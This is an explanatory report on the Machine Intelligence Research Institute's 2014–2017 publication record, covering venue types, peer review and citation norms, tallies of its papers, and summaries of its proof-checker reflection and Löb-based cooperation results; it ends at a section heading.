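# MIRI's publication record, venues and peer-review standing, 2014–2017

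## What was MIRI, and what does each kind of publication certify?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent disaster from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Today it mostly warns the public and governments about this risk. From 2013 to about 2018 it was mainly a mathematics group, with a small staff that tried to develop the theory designers of such an AI would need before they could trust it. It was not part of a university. Its papers appeared at refereed conferences and workshops, on the preprint server arXiv, on MIRI's own website and on web forums. These venues differ greatly in how much checking a paper gets before it appears.

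### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

According to MIRI's own timeline, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They aimed to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. Within about three years, Yudkowsky saw that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which its staff called "Friendly AI" and the field now calls alignment. Between 2006 and 2012, the institute put much of its effort into finding an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts that gave rise to the discussion site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

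Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. Researchers it had consulted said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

MIRI changed its work when it changed its name. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on outreach and put mathematics ahead of "strategic research", the study of how AI might develop and which interventions would help. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up outreach and had university prestige that MIRI could not match. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people knew enough to do it. Mathematics could gain academic "traction" more easily, since a mathematician can work on a precisely stated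 problem without sharing anyone's views about AI. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours after it appeared on the institute's blog. MIRI chose mathematics partly because it expected academics to respond, so it is fair to ask how they responded. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued this strategy.

In December 2014 MIRI released a research agenda with six supporting papers (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda, known since 2016 as "agent foundations", concerns how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained the approach by analogy with chess in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves.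 No computer could run that search, but engineers could see from his description what a practical chess program was approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

Most of the published work is on logical uncertainty, self-reference or decision theory. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, much as someone may know exactly how a machine is built without having worked out what it will do. The work on self-reference concerns how a system can trust a successor that reasons as it does, given Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. MIRI's version of decision theory is about what a deterministic agent should assume would happen if it took actions it will not take, for instance when its opponent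 is running a copy of the same program.

Outsiders found this work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI in 2016 and observed that the institute was not part of mainstream academia and that few people clearly had the background to assess its research. Others judged MIRI by its publication record. *Tumblr on MIRI*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, reproduces an argument with a pseudonymous critic, a physicist working in machine learning, who held that an organisation with "research institute" in its name should be judged on its papers and citations like any other. The reply was that MIRI had only just turned to mathematics. Whether the critic's standard was the right one depends partly on what papers and citations measure, which varies by field.

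### How three fields certify research

In peer review, a journal's editor or a conference's committee sends a paper to independent experts, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. All the fields MIRI worked in rely on peer review, but they use it for different kinds of publication.

Computer science differs from other sciences in where its research is published. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes rigorously reviewed conferences as the field's primary venue, equal or preferred to journals, with acceptance rates often below 20%. The Computing Research Association (CRA) published this guide for people who hire and promote computer scientists. Papers accepted at such conferences are called "archival conference papers" because they are printed in permanent proceedings. A 1999 CRA memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists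 and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, gives the reasons for preferring conferences. Conference papers reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for journal articles, and received four or five evaluations rather than two or three. However, authors had to accept page limits and had little time to polish their papers.

That preference is strongest among people who build systems. Theorists, also according to the CRA memo, have a long tradition of completing and extending their conference papers for journals. MIRI's papers consisted largely of definitions, theorems and proofs, so theorists are the closer comparison. Theorists treat a paper at a good conference as a real credential, and the journal version usually contains the full argument.

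Journal articles are the main form of publication in mathematics. Refereed journals supplied 80% of the items covered by the reviewing service Mathematical Reviews between 2001 and 2005, according to the American Mathematical Society (AMS) statement *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015). Publication is slow. The AMS guidelines for its own journals require an editor to write to the author with an explanation if 12 months have passed without a decision, and a 1992 survey put the average time to publication at 600 days. At that pace, a paper finished and submitted in December 2015 would have appeared in the summer of 2017. Some apparent gaps in a four-year publication record may therefore be papers still under review.

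Philosophy, where decision theory has its longest history, also relies on journals, and a conference talk adds little to a philosopher's or a physicist's record. The critic in *Tumblr on MIRI* counted MIRI's "peer reviewed papers" and its "conference presentations" separately. That is natural in physics but can undercount reviewed work in computer science, where a conference paper may have passed as much review as a journal article.

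### The ladder from forum post to journal

Arranged by how much outside checking they receive before they appear, the forms of publication that MIRI used run roughly as follows.

| Form | Who checks it beforehand | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum post | Nobody | Nothing; readers may object afterwards |
| Technical report | The institution that issues it | Whatever the institution chooses |
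| Preprint | The archive's moderators | That it is a scholarly paper on a suitable subject |
| Workshop paper | The organisers or a small committee | Fit with the meeting, and soundness at a fairly quick reading |
| Archival conference paper | Several reviewers, to a deadline | Novelty, soundness and interest, in competition for limited places |
| Journal article | An editor and one or more referees, over months or years | The same in more detail, usually with rounds of revision |

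The bottom three rungs involve no peer review. A technical report carries a number, an institution's name and a formal layout, so a newcomer can easily mistake it for a refereed paper. The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein is marked "technical report 2014–8", which means that MIRI published it itself. A preprint on arXiv gets a little more scrutiny, because moderators reject submissions that are off-topic or plainly not research. They do not referee papers, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the theorems are true.

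Preprints have a fairly good reputation in mathematics and computer science. Many mathematicians post one as a first step towards publication, as a working group of two international mathematical unions notes in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), and a good deal of significant research is on arXiv. If a journal later accepts the paper, the preprint was an early copy of a refereed article. Otherwise it remains an unrefereed paper, though it may be very good.

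Workshop papers are the hardest kind of publication to classify. A workshop is a small meeting, often attached to a large conference and sharing its name. Some workshops review submissions carefully and print proceedings, while others accept most submissions and keep no permanent record. A publication list entry that names a famous conference may therefore refer to the main conference, which accepts one in five submissions, or to a workshop attached to it.

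A text can also move from one kind of publication to another. MIRI's agenda began as a technical report, and in 2016 MIRI announced that it would appear the following year as a chapter in an anthology from the academic publisher Springer. Book chapters are hard to rank against other kinds of publication because the volume's editors choose them, often by invitation, and outside refereeing varies from book to book.

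The rungs are ordered by how much checking each one guarantees, but a paper can receive more than that. When Gowers read a draft on MIRI's blog, it got a better reader than many journals could have found. That was luck, because nobody had undertaken to read it, and a later visitor to the page could not tell whether an expert's silence meant approval or lack of interest.

### What peer review leaves open

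Acceptance is some evidence of importance, since a selective venue rejects papers that its reviewers find dull. The CRA memo calls this evidence "useful, but not definitive" because slight papers get into good venues and good papers appear in lesser ones. It recommends letters from experts who know the work as the more direct way to establish how much a contribution matters.

Even a perfect record in refereed journals would not have settled whether MIRI's research would make a future AI safer, which was MIRI's reason for doing it. A referee for a conference on theorem-proving software can judge whether a result about such software is new and correct, but is not asked whether it will make AI safer. Open Philanthropy kept the two questions separate when it assessed MIRI's papers. Its own technical advisers considered both how relevant the research was to reducing risks from AI and how much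 progress it had made, while the eight outside academics it commissioned were there to inform the judgement on progress.

Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a paper is free of error. Referees are unpaid and busy, and many check the steps that look doubtful but take routine ones on trust, so mistakes get through. Some very poor journals are also described as "peer-reviewed", so the name of the venue is more informative than that label. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* reports that about a fifth of the journals in the upper half of a widely used commercial ranking of mathematics journals were missing from zbMATH Open, an index that mathematicians curate. Some of the missing journals had little to do with mathematics, and others were known to be bad.

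The lack of refereeing matters less for a proof than for an experiment in one respect. A competent reader can check a proof on the page, whereas the reader of a laboratory study has to trust that the measurements took place as described. But Friedlander and McClure (2012), then president and executive director of the AMS, called refereeing vitally important to the integrity of mathematics even while praising arXiv for early circulation. Mathematicians build on one another's theorems, and few have time to re-prove everything they use. A referee's approval is also useful to readers who doubt their own ability to find errors, such as the critic in *Tumblr on MIRI*. He read MIRI's unrefereed papers on Löb's theorem, a result in logic close to Gödel's, and thought the main result looked right, but he would not trust himself to catch a subtle mistake.

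### What a citation count measures

A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a database that list it among their references, so the count depends on the database. Web of Science covers a selected list of journals. In 2008 it included fewer than half of the mathematics journals covered by the field's own reviewing services, according to *Citation Statistics* (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2008), a report for three international mathematical and statistical bodies. Google Scholar indexes whatever its software recognises as a paper, including preprints and some duplicates. It will nearly always give the higher figure for an organisation that published largely outside journals.

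Adler and colleagues object to the usual reading of citation counts as a measure of influence because it assumes that every citation means the same thing. They call that assumption unproven and probably wrong. An author may cite a paper because a proof depends on it, because it is a standard reference for the topic, or to disagree with it. Mathematics has a narrower range of reasons than most fields. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) points out that mathematicians cite the theorems they use and the work that shows why a problem is interesting, and that refutation and debate take up little of the literature.

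This is one reason mathematical papers get so few citations. They also have fewer authors, and there are no laboratory teams to cite their own earlier work. The AMS's citation statement in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* adds that the community is small and that papers take a long time to write and to digest.

The resulting differences are large. *The case against citation metrics* (2015), a blog post, interprets a chart in the report by Adler and colleagues as showing that mathematicians receive about a third as many citations as physicists and a sixth as many as life scientists. The gap between other fields can be wider. *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) reports that, among articles from 1999, those with 100 citations were about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. Adler and colleagues' chart also groups mathematics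 with computer science, which hides variation within computing. Amato and colleagues note that students in some areas of computing produce two or three papers in a whole PhD while students in others publish several a year, and that citation figures vary accordingly. A logic paper and a neural network paper may have quite different citation prospects even if both count as computer science.

Citations in mathematics also come late. Adler and colleagues examined more than three million of them and found that roughly 90% fell outside the two-year window used for the impact factor, the usual score for ranking journals. A 2017 citation count for a 2015 mathematics paper would have missed most of the citations such a paper can expect.

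Small citation counts are also unreliable, since a handful of citations from friends or the authors themselves can change a paper's apparent standing. In November 2023 Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, dropped mathematics from its annual list of highly cited researchers, explaining that publication and citation rates in the field were so low that small increases distorted the results.

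## What did MIRI publish from 2014 to 2017, and where?

MIRI's public list of its papers has 50 items under 2014 to 2017: 17 for 2014, 14 for 2015, 12 for 2016 and 7 for 2017. By the end of 2017, 13 of them had come out in a journal, a magazine or refereed conference proceedings. Another 27 had come out only as arXiv preprints or as reports, working papers and notes that MIRI issued itself. The remaining 10 were workshop papers and book chapters, where the amount of review varies.

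### Sorting the 50 items

Many of these papers exist in several versions, so this count includes each item once, under the year MIRI gives it, and classifies it by the most heavily reviewed version that existed by 31 December 2017. A technical report that later appeared at a conference therefore counts as a conference paper, as does a long paper that a conference published only in abridged form. The count excludes three books for general readers, which MIRI lists separately.

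| Strongest form by the end of 2017 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal or magazine article | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Book chapter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Archival conference paper | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Workshop paper | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| arXiv preprint only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Report, working paper or note | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| All items | 17 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 50 |

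The four journal and magazine pieces all date from 2014, and none belongs to the mathematical agenda. The longest, in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, examines famous predictions about AI and how they turned out. *Global Policy* published an article on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. *Think*, which publishes philosophy for a wide readership, ran a six-page case for Friendly AI. The fourth was a three-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the main American computing society. When MIRI announced the article, it described the magazine as the world's most-read peer-reviewed computer science publication. These pieces reached more readers than a mathematical paper would have, but they don't show that journal referees had approved MIRI's mathematics, none of which had appeared in a journal by the end of 2017.

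MIRI published its technical work at conferences instead. All nine archival conference papers are technical, and most are about self-reference, logical uncertainty or decision theory. Theorists often publish a conference paper first and a fuller journal version later, but MIRI's list has no fuller journal version of any of the nine.

Over the four years, MIRI largely stopped numbering its own reports and posted papers to arXiv instead, as the bottom two rows of the table show. Fourteen of the 16 reports and notes date from 2014 and 2015, while ten of the 11 preprints date from 2016 and 2017. Posting to arXiv made the papers easier for academics to find and cite, but arXiv does not referee papers. Of the 19 items listed under 2016 and 2017, three had reached an archival conference by the end of 2017 and none had reached a journal, though they had had less time to get through review than the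 earlier papers.

### The conferences

The nine conference papers appeared at seven meetings, which differ a good deal in standing.

The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which covers machine learning and reasoning with probabilities, ranks highest. Its 2017 grade from CORE, an Australasian ranking of computing conferences, was A*, the top grade, according to the *UAI* page in ConfIDent, a database of academic events. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" and "Safely Interruptible Agents", both on MIRI's list, appeared at UAI in 2016.

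In its *Reviewing Criteria*, AUAI, the association that runs UAI, asked that year's referees to score papers on novelty, technical quality, significance and writing, and called novelty arguably the most important. Referees also gave an overall score from 1 to 7, where 5 meant a good paper that the referee voted to accept but could tolerate seeing rejected "because of the low acceptance rate". AUAI warned that, unlike at a journal, nobody would have time to check authors' corrections before printing. UAI had accepted about a third of its submissions the year before, according to AUAI's *Submission Stats*. The biggest machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, were somewhat harder to get into, with acceptance rates of 24% each in 2016, according to MIT's *Conference statistics* page.

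MIRI published one paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, at Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), a specialist meeting for people who build and use proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. It appears in the proceedings edited by Urban and Zhang (2015). ITP's audience had no particular interest in the safety of future AI, so the paper had to succeed as a contribution to theorem proving.

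Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK) brings together logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists to discuss subjects close to MIRI's own. Lang (2017), in *Proceedings Sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, thanked his reviewers for "careful (and sometimes very long) reviews". He received a record number of submissions that year and wrote that he had to reject some papers that could otherwise have been accepted. He accepted 18 papers as talks and 19 as posters with a short presentation, which ranked below talks. The proceedings print both kinds in one alphabetical sequence, so a reader cannot tell from them which kind MIRI's paper was.

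MIRI's paper on reflective oracles appeared in the 2015 proceedings of Logic, Rationality and Interaction (LORI), which was in substance an archival conference. Authors submitted papers of up to 12 pages, and Springer printed 39 papers in its long-running series of computer science proceedings. The PhilEvents *CFP* notice for 2015 invited papers to a "conference", but van der Hoek, Holliday and Wang (2015), who edited the proceedings, called it a workshop in the subtitle of *Logic, Rationality, and Interaction*. A critic going by titles alone would therefore rank the paper's venue too low.

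The other four papers went to the conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), a small annual meeting on machines with broad, humanlike competence. According to the AGI Society's *AGI-14 @ Quebec City, Canada*, the society organises the conference in cooperation with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American body in the field. The papers appeared in three volumes, all titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014), Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015), and Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016).

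The AGI meetings refereed their papers, and well-known researchers such as Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published there. But the community was small. Ben Goertzel, who edited all three volumes, also has three papers in the 2015 volume, according to dblp's *AGI 2015* contents page. That page lists 41 papers, 23 as talks and 18 as posters, and both of MIRI's were talks.

The table gives acceptance figures for every meeting except LORI. They count posters and short papers as well as full ones.

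| Meeting | Papers on MIRI's list | Accepted | Submitted | Share | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI 2014 | 1 | 30 | 65 | 46% | Goertzel and colleagues |
| AGI 2015 | 2 | 41 | 72 | 57% | Bieger and colleagues |
| ITP 2015 | 1 | 27 | 54 | 50% | Urban and Zhang |
| UAI 2016 (figures for 2015) | 2 | 99 | 291 | 34% | AUAI |
| AGI 2016 | 1 | 36 | 67 | 54% | Steunebrink and colleagues |
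| TARK 2017 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 41% | Lang |

None of these acceptance rates is near the 20% that the most selective computing conferences report. They are also hard to compare with one another. Few people submit speculatively to a specialist meeting on proof assistants, because preparing a submission takes months of work with unfamiliar software. Such a meeting can accept half its submissions and still have a higher standard than one that accepts a quarter of a more mixed pool. A high acceptance rate is harder to defend this way for the AGI conference, whose topics were much broader and easier to write about. Even without the AGI papers, five remain: two at a top-ranked conference and three at specialist meetings in logic, rationality and theorem proving.

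### The workshops

Six of the eight workshop papers went to workshops at AAAI's annual conference. One went to a 2014 workshop on cooperation among agents that have not coordinated beforehand. Two went to a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics, including "Corrigibility", on AI systems that accept correction from their operators. Three went to a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society, including "Quantilizers", on agents that deliberately stop short of maximising, and "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", which was a poster. The seventh paper went to a meeting on ethics at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and the eighth to the Formal Epistemology Workshop, an annual gathering of philosophers who work on probability and rational belief.

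No item on MIRI's list for these years appeared in the main proceedings of AAAI or IJCAI. IJCAI's 2016 call for papers restricted submissions of work that had appeared elsewhere, but exempted papers from workshops with a limited audience and "without published proceedings". For IJCAI's purposes, such a paper was still unpublished, and its authors could submit it to a formal venue later.

### Later versions

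"The Value Learning Problem", by Nate Soares, concerns how an AI system could learn what people value. Its classification has changed over time, though its text has stayed nearly the same. According to MIRI's *Revisions* page, MIRI issued the paper on 29 January 2015 as technical report 2015–4. Soares made the only substantial edit on record in March 2016, and the paper then went to the IJCAI workshop that summer. In 2018 Chapman and Hall reprinted it in the anthology *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. The paper would have counted as an unrefereed report in 2015 and was a workshop paper by the end of 2017. MIRI now lists it as a book chapter dated 2018.

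The research agenda also began as a report and later became a chapter in a Springer anthology. MIRI edited it for the book in June 2015 and immediately put the new version online. In July 2016, MIRI renamed it to distinguish it from a second agenda it had just written, on machine learning. The anthology appeared in May 2017, so for most of the period people who read or cited the agenda were using a document that MIRI had published itself, although it is listed as a chapter in the tally above.

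A later cut-off changes the tally more where it matters most, in the journals. Three papers that stood lower down at the end of 2017 have since gone to journals, on MIRI's own listing:

- Andrew Critch's paper on a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, a preprint from 2016, appeared in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.
- "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, went from the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017 to *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.
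- Vanessa Kosoy's long 2016 preprint on estimating the answers to hard computations, now with Alexander Appel as co-author, has the date 2020 and the note "forthcoming" in the *Journal of Applied Logics*.

Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", a 2017 preprint, also appeared at a conference on AI and ethics in 2018. If these and the reprint of "The Value Learning Problem" are counted, the 50 items consist of 7 journal or magazine articles, 3 book chapters, 10 conference papers, 6 workshop papers, 8 preprints and 16 reports and notes. The total for journals and archival conferences rises from 13 to 17.

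The agenda had no journal articles by the end of 2017. By a later count it has three, including one that is forthcoming, and two of the journals are leading ones in logic and philosophy. A critic who pointed to the absence of journal papers in 2016 was right at the time, though some were already in progress. None of the 16 reports, working papers and notes has since appeared in a more formal venue.

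### Joint papers, duplicates and dates

Much of the list is joint work with people employed elsewhere, especially the papers in the best venues, so the count depends on which authors make a paper MIRI's. Jan Leike, first author of "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", was not on MIRI's staff, though his co-authors Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein were. "Safely Interruptible Agents" is by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong was also a MIRI research associate, an outside collaborator with a formal tie to the institute. If a paper counts only when its first author was a MIRI employee by the time it appeared, both of these UAI papers are excluded and the conference total falls from nine to seven.

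That rule gives MIRI too little credit in the first case, where two of the three authors were its own researchers. It seems about right in the second, since the paper was at least as much DeepMind's and Oxford's as MIRI's. Three of the four journal and magazine pieces from 2014 also have a co-author from the Future of Humanity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI until June 2015, was the first author on two of the four.

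The boundary is harder to draw for work by associates. MIRI's *New paper* notice for the ITP result describes Ramana Kumar as an associate, and the result built on his earlier work with other collaborators. Scott Garrabrant was an associate when he and his co-authors released "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" in October 2015, and he joined the staff that December. But MIRI did not claim everything its associates wrote. Abram Demski, another associate, had a paper of his own among the AGI posters in 2015 and co-wrote another at AGI 2016, and neither is on the list.

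Some papers' author lists changed between versions. The Benford paper had six authors as a report and seven when published at AGI, and MIRI's main list still gives the original six. "Cheating Death in Damascus" listed Soares first at the workshop and Levinstein first in the journal.

Duplicates inflate the total slightly. MIRI usually lists an abridgement under the longer paper's entry, as it did with "Reflective Oracles" and "Toward Idealized Decision Theory". But it has three separate entries for logical induction, its 2016 approach to logical uncertainty: the full paper, an abridged report and the TARK paper, all by the same five authors. Two 2014 items on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code also have the same six authors. Merging each group into one entry, and keeping the best venue, would reduce the list from 50 items to 47. The conference and workshop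 totals would not change, because the three entries removed would be two preprints and a report.

Conference referees approved shortened versions of "Reflective Oracles" and "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", and the longer papers contain material the referees may never have seen. A count of only what referees read would include the short versions and treat the long ones as preprints.

The years on the list are also unreliable as publication dates. "Corrigibility" is listed under 2014 because MIRI released it as a report that year, but the workshop took place in 2015. "Quantilizers" is listed under 2016, the year of its workshop, though MIRI had announced it in 2015. The Benford paper is listed under 2015, but dblp's *AGI 2016* contents page places it in a volume from July 2016. By meeting date, one of the nine conference papers belongs to 2014, four to 2015, three to 2016 and one to 2017.

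Two more journal articles are listed under 2013, and so are not among the 50, but were printed later. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey, appeared in *Physica Scripta* in 2014. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers, began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2015. Counting by print date would raise the journal and magazine total for 2014–2017 from four to six. Neither paper is part of the mathematical agenda.

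### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

These counts exclude work that MIRI researchers published only as forum posts. Until 2015, the natural place for such posts was LessWrong. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, academics whom MIRI had directed there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

MIRI opened a separate site for technical discussion, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, on 18 March 2015. As MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) explained, researchers had already been using it in private for several months. The posts were short technical pieces, with titles such as "An implementation of modal UDT" and "Uniqueness of UDT for transparent universes". (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is one of the theories of choice that MIRI studied.)

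In their first welcome message, the moderators ruled out recent advances in AI and machine learning, as well as anything that nobody could yet usefully put in mathematical form. One commenter on LessWrong objected to the exclusion of AI, called the forum an ivory tower and argued that theory and engineering normally advance together. A contributor who worked for MIRI replied that an argument about whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but a report of how well it did on standard tasks would not. After complaints, the moderators softened the wording so that general advances in machine learning were off-topic unless they applied directly to a more relevant subject.

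MIRI counted forum posts as output. In June 2015, the month he became executive director, Nate Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. Asked how MIRI measured its own success, he listed forum posts, papers written, papers in conferences and journals, and papers in prestigious venues.

The amount of work that stayed on the forum can only be estimated roughly. None of the eight early posts named in MIRI's launch notice shares a title with any of the 50 listed items, but some of the ideas did get into papers. A post by Soares on why an agent should not simply condition on its own action addresses the central problem of "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", and one by Fallenstein on "utility indifference" concerns a proposal that "Corrigibility" examines. In its review of 2015, MIRI wrote that many of its later publications had grown out of forum material,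 beginning with Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem.

The same review also covers work that had not appeared in a paper. LaVictoire and others had new results on how agents that reason by proof might bargain and divide gains, but the list includes no paper by LaVictoire on that subject. Taylor had begun posting her thoughts on specifying values. Three associates, Kosoy, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had produced what MIRI called "a string of promising results" on the forum, and Kosoy's, at least, fed into later preprints. By comparison, the review mentions about 17 papers. Most individual posts probably never became papers, but most of the results that MIRI thought worth reporting to its donors did, often a year or more later. The list of 50 items therefore leaves out much of what MIRI's researchers wrote, but a much smaller share of their main results.

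## What did the conference and workshop papers prove?

The papers that passed review mostly prove theorems about idealised programs. Some concern a program that must trust or predict another program as capable as itself. Others concern an agent that its operators may need to stop, or one whose designers specified its goal badly. Referees checked some papers more thoroughly than others, and at UAI, the highest-ranked venue, they accepted a paper with a flaw that was corrected only nine years later.

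### A proof checker that reasons about itself

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), the ITP paper, uses the example of an operating system to explain why a logic might need to reason about itself. The system installs a new version of itself whenever it receives a proof that the new version is safe. It is only as safe as its proof checker, so its designers want a guarantee that whatever the checker accepts is true. Logicians call such a guarantee, that any provable statement is true, a reflection principle.

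No consistent logic of reasonable strength can prove the full principle about itself. One case of the principle is "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1." Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the logic cannot prove that.

Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguished outer HOL, the logic the user works in, from inner HOL, a description of the same logic written inside outer HOL as a mathematical object. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, meaning under every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies the axioms. But an interpretation could give "number" or "safe" a different meaning from the user's, so truth in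 a model did not yet guarantee truth in outer HOL.

To close the gap, they wrote a program that handles one statement at a time. It breaks the statement into its smallest parts and works upwards, proving at each step that the inner copy of a part, interpreted in a specially built model, means the same as the outer original. The last step proves this for the whole statement. Together with the earlier result, this gives the reflection principle for that statement, which says that if inner HOL proves the copy, the original holds. The method is "proof-producing" because HOL4 checks the theorem from each step, so the user does not have to trust the program's roughly 1,800 lines of code.

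Because of Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or taking all their subsets. Set theorists often study such cardinals, but the usual axioms do not prove that they exist. With one cardinal, the principle covers one round of self-trust. To cover a chain of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism, in which a version that must stay safe through t further updates may rely on t nested cardinals. Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover, so the remaining cardinals are still enough.

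HOL4 checked the theorems, so their correctness did not depend on the referees. Acceptance at ITP shows that specialists found the technique new and interesting. It shows little about AI safety, because "safe" in the paper stands for any property a user defines, and the paper leaves building a self-modifying system to future work. MIRI's more practical reason for the project was that theory alone could mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties lie. The work did reveal some difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The planned next step was to build toy agents that reason using the reflection principle. Later work has drawn more on the foundations than on that principle. For example, *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, started from Kumar's formalisation of HOL.

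### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem extends Gödel's obstacle to every statement. If a logic proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p. A logic can therefore establish its own reliability only for statements it can prove anyway, which limits self-trust. Critch (2016), however, used the theorem to obtain a positive result in game theory in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

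The setting is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does, so standard theory predicts that both defect. Game theorists already knew that programs could avoid this outcome. If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, its opponent does best by being a copy. But if someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two defect against each other.

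Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches all proofs of up to k characters for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other when k is large enough, though it seems that both must defect, since each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

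Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a short enough proof of p exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the logic can prove "if p is provable, then p". By Löb's theorem, the logic then proves p, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument has a gap, because Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, and a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version that closes this gap. Suppose a logic proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters then p(k) is true. Then it proves p(k) for all k above some threshold, as long as f grows fast enough. The required growth rate depends on the length of k, which takes about log k characters to write, and on the space needed to prove that a proof exists,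 which is usually more than the proof itself takes. Critch expected the extra space to be modest for well-designed proof software, in which case f only has to outgrow log k.

Critch then showed that FairBot is one of many such programs. Any two programs, even in different languages, will cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if both can search far enough. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because a sound logic contains no proof that a defector will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, had already shown the same behaviour, but its agents searched proofs of unlimited length, so no computer could run them. Critch's programs could run in principle, but his theorem gives no figure for how far they must search, which leaves open whether the search would be practical.

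The paper's eventual publication in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* is good evidence that the theorem is correct and of interest to logicians. Critch also argued that the theorem has wider importance, which the proof does not establish. He pointed out that Thomas Schelling began his study of nuclear deterrence with very simple games, and suggested that simple games between programs might likewise prepare people for AI systems that can inspect one another.

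Other researchers have kept using the idea. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how compatible different kinds of robustly cooperating programs are, and Critch wrote about the subject again that year with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) again derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, though without a limit on proof length.

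### Reflective oracles

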